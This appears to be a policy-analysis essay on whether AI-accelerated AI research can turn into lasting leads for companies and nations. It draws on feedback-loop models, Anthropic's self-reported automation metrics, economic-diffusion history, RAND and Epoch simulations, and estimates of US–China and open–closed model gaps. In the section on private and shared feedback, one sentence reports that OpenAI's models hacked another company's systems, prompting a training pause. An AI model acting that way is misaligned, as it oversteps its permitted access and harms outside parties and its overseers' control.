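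The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that an explosion is certain, because progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

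Other loops involve hardware, since AI can help design chips. The loops differ greatly in speed. Ord suggests that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while developing a better training method takes months. A developer can revise the software around a finished model in seconds, but Ord doubts that this alone would improve a model very much.

### What slows it down

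Labor is only one input to AI research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out that speeding up the labor fivefold need not speed up AI progress fivefold. Suppose a project spends half its time on researchers' work and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the researchers' half five times faster, the project goes only about 1.7 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

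Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has already run into it. The company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its models now write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments. A model that proposes ten times as many experiments helps much less if the developer cannot run them. Researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or make them smaller, but nobody knows how much this would help. One study of how well extra labor can replace experimental compute had inconclusive results.

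Smaller experiments may also miss methods that help only at large scale. Another study cited in the same paper found that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If a developer's compute stopped growing, better algorithms might soon stop helping.

Each trip around the loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows why it matters with an old thought experiment about chips that double in speed every two years. If AI running on those chips did all the design work, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But every round has some minimum length, because engineers still have to make and test the chips. If that minimum were three months, progress would settle at four doublings a year, which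 is extremely fast but no longer accelerating.

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI is also likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result, so it may exhaust those improvements while others remain. Suppose that training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Training then needs 55 percent as much compute as before, and further work on that part cannot bring the figure below 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when the part AI cannot improve becomes the limit.

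### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the developer adds no more staff or compute. The simplest version of the condition assumes that AI does all the research. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, *A*, then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Two things reduce the benefit. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. And ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *A* makes the next percentage gain 2^φ times harder, where φ (phi) measures how quickly this happens. Ord derives an equation in which

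growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − φ)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than φ. With λ at 0.7 and φ at 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. If φ is 1 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 19 percent. In the growth law for two states, β is 1.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

The ratio λ/φ is the **return to research**, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, the return has to exceed 1.

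People still do much of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- the return to research
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent

If these were 1, 0.4 and 2, for example, their product would be 0.8, so the loop would not sustain itself. Progress would slow unless the developer kept adding staff or compute.

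If staff and compute grow steadily, a constant product *p* below 1 eventually makes algorithmic progress 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as it would be without AI's help, the same formula as the stake multiplier. Progress is twice as fast at 0.5 and five times as fast at 0.8. A developer that had this feedback to itself could therefore pull well ahead even without an intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 how much progress might follow once AI could do all AI research. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

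Ord warns that measuring returns over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion. A product above 1 may fall below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder, and a product below 1 may rise. He thinks such measurements are still evidence, but recommends that developers also report how long each cycle of the loop takes.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility of such an intelligence explosion seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they list his article among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

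Thorstad argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually end any growth. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, as in chess.

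His evidence on ideas includes economists' finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the loop. Over the same decades, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and chip density by about 35 percent, so the return to research was about 5. That would have been more than enough for acceleration if chips had been able to do the research themselves and factories could have kept up. The objection is stronger for AI algorithms, where the estimated return is close to 1.

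The chess example depends on the scale used, since steady gains in Elo rating are exponential gains in strength. Ord also expects physical limits to make growth level off, but a lot of growth could happen first.

Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer, because compute and training time do limit the speed of research, and nobody has measured well by how much. But a lead can grow even if progress is less dramatic than in the hypothesis he rejects. If AI made research ten times faster, its owner would make a decade's worth of progress in a year.

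### What developers have measured

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic and describe its own work. No outsider has checked those in the table.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 | It counts lines of code, not their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
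| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | It depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| How often Claude's next step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

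In the training-code task, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is therefore useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold figure does not mean real training is 52 times faster. The task also has a fixed goal and a result that a computer can check, and AI should do best on tasks of this kind.

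The test of next steps comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the answer with what the researcher had done. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's judgment has improved, but these results do not show that it is better than a researcher's.

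In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all their experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

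The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026, covers more of the company's work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calls this level "leading", and it accounts for the 26 percent. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

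The index records who does the work, not how fast research advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research if that quarter had never been the bottleneck. Averages like this can also hide which tasks AI has yet to automate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI has automated each one. Researchers can use such a list to track whether AI is automating the slow steps too.

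Estimates of the overall effect are much lower than 52-fold. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Workers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a later METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

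Progress itself may have sped up less than individual work. Anthropic reported in September 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's chart of its models' performance on real research tasks was flat. Anthropic's finding is also self-reported, but a company that wants to impress investors has little reason to understate its progress. These results are compatible with the large gains on single tasks if most of the time now goes into steps that AI hasn't sped up.

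### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to check the evidence against their condition for a self-sustaining loop. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a 7-point gain would have to roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

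The actual gain was probably smaller than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Even if their productivity did quadruple after that, the gain was about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. Under the earlier formula, 9 percent per point would eventually make algorithmic progress a little over twice as fast as without AI. If productivity only doubled, progress would eventually be about 1.4 times as fast.

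But the threshold is very uncertain. The table changes only their assumption about the speed of algorithmic progress, using other estimates they report.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, main stage of training only) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times (the authors' choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

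In the last row, even 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and if all the gain had come in the last eight, each would have been worth about 19 percent. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress is not keeping pace, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

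The paper concludes that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. That is reasonable, though the data could also support a more confident or a more skeptical reading. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration unlikely soon. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent, that growth in effective compute (compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. They made those forecasts before most of the gains Anthropic has reported. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, but such a system would not necessarily speed up progress.

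Even a self-sustaining loop may improve only some abilities. AI might become extremely good at mathematics and at speeding up training code without getting much better at tasks like planning a military campaign, where nobody can check thousands of attempts automatically. A state's lead on AI tests could then grow quickly while its lead in useful power grew slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although a narrow system might discover methods that help more widely.

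### Private and shared feedback

AI that speeds up research does so for anyone who can use it, including the leader's rivals, so a speedup alone is not enough to determine which developer benefits.

Suppose people working without AI would need six months to get from the follower's level to the leader's. The leader keeps its best model in-house and works three times as fast as people alone. The follower uses an older model that the leader has released, and works twice as fast as people alone. After a year, the leader has done the equivalent of 36 months of unaided human work and the follower 24, so the gap has grown from 6 months of such work to 18. At its current speed, the follower would now need nine months to reach the leader's current level, up from three.

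Now suppose the leader releases its best model immediately. Both the leader and the follower do 36 months' worth of research in the year, and the gap stays at 6 months' worth, which the follower can cover in only two months at that pace. Shared feedback speeds up everyone's research without stretching the lead, and it can shorten the time the follower needs to catch up.

Developers use their best models before others can. A chart in Anthropic's report marks when its staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from the later release. If a leader kept each new model to itself for two months and had the speeds in the example, it would gain two months' worth of research per model, which the follower could make up in about a month. A short head start therefore adds little unless the in-house model is much better than the released one or the leader can repeat the advantage with every model.

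Rivals can use at least the best open-weight models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3 percent on a ranking based on people's votes, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). The comparison leaves out unreleased models, which matter most when a lab privately uses its own AI to speed up its research.

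Espionage can end a private advantage too. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think it would make any lead in superintelligence short-lived. A rival that stole the leader's best model could immediately use it for its own research.

A rival that had the same model would still need the compute to run it. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many, and its experiments would have to wait longer. In the example, the lead would grow just as much if the follower had the leader's best model but could run only enough copies to double its research speed.

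A leader with more compute can therefore gain from the loop even when everyone has the same models. If it has more compute only because export controls keep chips from its rival, the growing lead does not count as strong cumulativity. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

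The leader may also have to slow down first, because its systems are the first to become dangerous in new ways and it can't learn from anyone else's experience. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A follower that kept going during such a pause would catch up. Anthropic warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and gives this as a reason a pause would need verification.

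If AI sped up AI research more than it does now, developers would have more reason to keep their best models to themselves, because every release would also speed up their rivals' research. Withholding a model currently brings little benefit if rivals have one nearly as good, but the benefit would be much larger if an in-house model could do most of the research on its own. However, a developer that withheld its best models would also give up sales, and it needs money to buy compute for its research.

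## Can an AI lead be turned into faster growth and greater national power?

A better AI model makes a country more powerful only if several other things happen. People have to use the model and become more productive by using it. The economy has to produce more as a result, and someone has to spend part of the extra income on more compute or a stronger military.

The gain from an AI lead can shrink at each step from better models to faster growth to greater national power. For example, a country with the best model can gain less from AI than a rival whose firms adopt AI more widely. Suppose country A's model raises the output of firms that use it by 15 percent, while country B's older model raises it by 10 percent. If firms that produce a fifth of A's output adopt A's model, and firms that produce two-fifths of B's output adopt B's, A's economy grows by 3 percent and B's by 4 percent.

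### Inventing first or spreading widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions went much like this example. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarizes the book as arguing that long-run growth comes from adopting such a technology across many sectors, not from dominating a few leading industries. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology through one country's economy, not to its rivals.

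Ding argues against the leading-sector view, which holds that a country rises by being first in a few new, fast-growing industries. On this view, the country earns temporary monopoly profits and pulls ahead before others can copy it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, in which great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

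The two views differ on the decades before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and its firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. On the leading-sector view, Germany should have become the strongest economy. But by 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than twice Germany's share.

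Ding attributes much of America's rise to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American firms used them first for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The United States also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could use the machines in one industry after another. Invention mattered less. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a *New Yorker* comment quoted by Princeton University Press, Ding's publisher.

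The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal, iron and oil, so its engineers were not the only reason for its growth. And Germany's chemical lead did bring it military power. The Haber-Bosch process let Germany make explosives without imported saltpeter, which helped it keep fighting for four years under the British blockade. Strength in a leading sector may therefore determine whether a country can sustain a war, even if it doesn't make that country's economy the largest.

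If Ding is right, a workforce that knows how to apply AI would be a more cumulative asset than being first to build a powerful model, which is not very cumulative in itself. Rivals need years to train such a workforce, and it also helps a country adopt the next general-purpose technology. AI could be an exception if it speeds up AI research enough to lengthen the inventor's lead, or if it becomes able to reorganize a firm with little help from skilled workers.

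### From adoption to output

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, indicate that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that pace, half of all US firms would be using it in a little under five years. But a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

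McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A year earlier, 27 percent were. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

That flat figure has several possible explanations. The companies that already profited may be profiting more, which the question would miss. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case the country gains even though profits don't rise. Or the agents may not be saving much yet. When factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little until they rearranged the whole factory. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's study of AI and the balance of power,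 that users of AI may be at a similar stage.

A study of software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang shows more directly where the gain is lost. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and users have no more time than before to try new programs. Download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, so the study may understate the benefit. But even in programming, where AI is unusually strong, most of the extra activity did not become extra products.

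Accidents can reduce the gain further. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should compare the benefits of AI net of the damage it does, such as leaked data and disrupted services. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

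Ding describes a sprint to build advanced AI followed by a marathon to spread it. Jackson adds that accidents can offset some of the gains. A leader that gains 5 percent of output from AI but loses 2 percent to accidents has a smaller net gain than a follower that gains 4 percent and loses half a percent. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, so it isn't known whether accident losses will be anywhere near that large. Followers may also be able to learn from the leader's accidents without suffering the losses themselves.

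### Would ten times the compute bring much faster science?

AI could also raise output by speeding up science. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times the AI compute of an adversary could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they leave the question open. They write that the case that AI will speed up science is getting stronger, but that there are very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward.

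Some of the evidence suggests that the country with more compute has an advantage. The developers that first reached important thresholds were those that invested most heavily in compute. Models have also tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever reaches one threshold first may reach many others first. But better algorithms have also brought very fast progress, and many groups are close behind the leaders.

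Ten times as much compute would probably produce much less than ten times as much scientific progress. If extra AI researchers duplicated one another's work as much as in the earlier example (λ = 0.7), ten times as many would do about five times as much. Laboratory work that AI could not speed up would reduce the gain further, as Amdahl's law implies. A country may also use most of its compute to answer customers' questions rather than to do science, and rivals can read the discoveries it publishes.

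More compute might matter most when a problem has a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where some moves look good until a planner thinks far enough ahead to see the trap. If one side can look eight decisions ahead and the other only six, the first can set traps that the second cannot see, so a modest difference in compute may have a large effect. It is much less certain how far ahead computers can look in a real war than in a game, because information is poor and the enemy is trying to deceive them.

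If important thresholds require far more compute than anyone has used so far, perhaps only the United States and China could reach them, and other countries could keep falling further behind. If the thresholds require little compute, small groups could reach them too. A country could also weaken itself by spending heavily on AI when something else would have helped it more. OpenAI has an interest in governments believing that compute matters, but it discusses this risk openly in its paper.

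For economic growth, the paper cites Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates this loop:

1. The world invests in chips, data centers and research.
2. The investment increases effective compute, through both more hardware and better algorithms.
3. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now, and do them more cheaply.
4. Output rises, and the world invests part of the increase in more AI.

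According to Pruet and colleagues, the model implies that world productivity would double in three years, growing about 26 percent a year, if AGI needed a training run only 2,500 times larger than any so far. They also cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 2,500-fold increase would take about five years.

The result depends heavily on its "if". The size of the training run needed for AGI is something the user of the model assumes, not something the model finds. Epoch AI also makes several simplifying assumptions:

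- A benevolent planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of making people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future.
- The list of tasks in the economy is fixed, and enough compute can eventually automate them.
- Workers whom AI replaces either all move smoothly to other tasks or all stop working for good.
- Shortages of data do not hold AI back.
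- Productivity does not grow for any reason other than AI.

The last assumption slows growth in the model, while the planner's foresight probably speeds it up, since real investors are uncertain and competing companies can't capture all the benefits of their research. The model includes the cost of building data centers and factories quickly. But it treats the world as a single economy, so even if its growth forecast is right, it cannot show whether the leading country would gain more than its rivals.

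### From output to military strength

A richer country does not automatically have a stronger military. If AI raised a country's output by 5 percent and the country kept spending 3 percent of output on defense, its military spending would rise by only 0.15 percent of output. The government could spend more, but it would have to take the money from something else.

The armed forces also have to be able to use what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared a force that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Nearly all the people they interviewed had worked on this problem directly, and many regarded adoption as the decisive factor.

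Pruet and colleagues think private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. The US Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. A government could benefit from a very large research effort that it didn't pay for, but AI companies have built their data centers to serve customers.

The paper proposes two measures of how much of this capacity a state could use. National Inference Compute would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government would need to put the country's compute to use for a national purpose after deciding to do so. A country with less compute than its rival could be better prepared for a crisis if its government could redirect that compute in days while the rival needed months. How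 much safer extra military strength would make a country is a separate question, especially between nuclear powers.

### Could one country pull away?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. Forethought uses the same comparison to ask how one country might come to produce more than half of world output, which it would need to do to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from about 25 percent to about 73 percent.

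Forethought argues that growth would accelerate after AGI because a country could turn output into more workers. Today a country that doubles its output does not double its population, but with AGI it could spend the money on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

Dependence on foreign suppliers would make it harder for a leader to pull away. For example, no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that already produced more than half of world output would still do so afterward, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover quickly. But this assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. A leader that needed a foreign part to make its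 robots could lose much more than the country that made the part.

Forethought also explains why trade might spread the gains from AI even if no rival copied the models. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, workers in a German factory might use an American AI system to learn how to build better robots. If several American companies competed to sell this service, its price would fall and the German firm would keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

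*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models the contest between a leading and a following bloc. The title refers to an economic lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology, AI adoption, and hardware.

One way for the lead to grow is through use. The more a bloc uses AI, the more it learns about improving it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If there is enough hardware, the gap grows when

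*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

Here *β* (beta) is how much a lead in use adds to the lead in technology each year, and *ρ* (rho) is how much a lead in technology adds to the lead in use. The two *λ*s are the rates at which the leads in technology and use would change on their own, and both are negative when leads fade. If each lead fades by 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04, so the gap grows if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for AGI, and Sytsma tries values from 0 to 1.

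If hardware is scarce, the lead can grow through reinvestment. The richer bloc buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns more and becomes richer still. In a third case, the technology lead directly produces further gains in technology, as it would if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these and other quantities. After 20 years, about a fifth were converging. In about half, the leader's income had grown to at least 100 times the follower's. The rest were diverging more slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer.

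These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The rate at which a technology lead changes on its own was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so the lead should have grown on its own in about 2,500 runs, and 1,942 of those ended with a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5 percent, ended with a gap that large. Without a strong AI research loop, economic feedback rarely produced overwhelming dominance, even though the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and largely leaves out trade.

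A hundredfold gap was also easier to prevent when the leader had no self-feeding technology lead. Sytsma tested a medium-strength policy of restricting the leader's technology and hardware once its income reached five times the follower's. The policy prevented the gap in 68 percent of the cases without such a lead, but in only 6 percent of the cases with one.

The study's companion post, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that two countries with equally capable models can have very different economic results. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. But a country that matches a rival's models may still lack the chips to run enough copies of them, or the firms and workers to use them well.

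### A company's loop and a country's growth

Compounding is clearest today in the finances of AI companies. A company sells access to its models, buys more compute with the revenue, and uses the compute to train better models and serve more customers. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported a figure close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026).

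Spending on computing infrastructure has also risen steeply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

But AI revenue does not yet cover this spending. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue almost as high as OpenAI's. Even if both figures are right, the two companies together take in less than a fifth of what the four giants planned to spend, and both have many other costs. The giants also sell their own AI services, but much of their money comes from older businesses, such as advertising and retail, and from borrowing. If investors lost confidence before AI revenue caught up, the spending could fall quickly.

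The loop also does not clearly favor the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very fast, and each can use its revenue to catch up with the other. One company could pull away from the others only if it kept its customers when rivals offered similar models at lower prices.

A company's growth can also differ greatly from its country's. If a developer takes customers from another American company, its revenue rises without making the United States much richer. When it buys chips made in Taiwan, part of the money goes abroad. When it sells a model to a German manufacturer, much of the increase in productivity may occur in Germany. But a country can gain more than its AI companies do, since a cheap model may save users far more than they pay for it.

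So far, compounding is visible in the link from revenue to compute, though investors' money and older businesses also strengthen that link. Adoption is rising, but the pace looks more steady than explosive. The weakest link researchers have measured, at least in software, is from more work to more output. This evidence does not show that AI has yet made the leading country's economy or military grow faster than its rivals'. Such an advantage would become more likely if software releases and sales began to rise as fast as coding activity, and if output also kept pace with work in industries where AI now helps less.

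## Have leads at the AI frontier widened or shrunk?

Since 2023, researchers have tracked the gaps between the leading companies, between closed and open-weight models, and between the United States and China. The leading companies are much closer together than they were in 2023. The best open-weight and Chinese models still trail the best American ones, by three to eight months in most recent estimates.

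### The leading companies

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, the longest lead on record, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

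Companies keep the lead for longer than these figures suggest, because a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. Epoch AI's scores put OpenAI first from April to November 2025, with four models in a row, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Some changes of leader may not be real, since Epoch AI counts any rise in the score, even one within the margin of error.

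The time another company takes to match a particular model is a more informative measure, and it has fallen from about a year to about three months. Anthropic needed almost a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and 12 weeks later xAI's Grok 4 scored a fraction of a point higher. Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5. These are only a few cases, and OpenAI's rivals may have been slow to match GPT-4 partly because many began spending heavily only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022.

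In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark score within about four points of one another. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-point gap equals three to four months of progress.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI therefore gets similar results whether it compares open with closed models or China with the United States. The two comparisons involve mostly the same models, so neither independently confirms the other.

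*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. The next big advance was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI released its first.

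Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were an average of three months and 7 index points behind from January 2023 to October 2025. It put the gap at four months and 8 points for January to May 2026. The increase is small, and the margin of error on the newer figure runs from 7 to 11 points.

The four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open-weight model can pass this test even if it scores somewhat lower. If it had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months.

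Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap was largest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached a score that American models had first passed five months earlier. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops, so a single reading depends a good deal on who released a model last.

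The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, runs its own tests of AI models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found the model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses both short tasks and long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A third estimate comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index of public tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The results for GLM-5.2 vary by a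 factor of two:

| What the test covered | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
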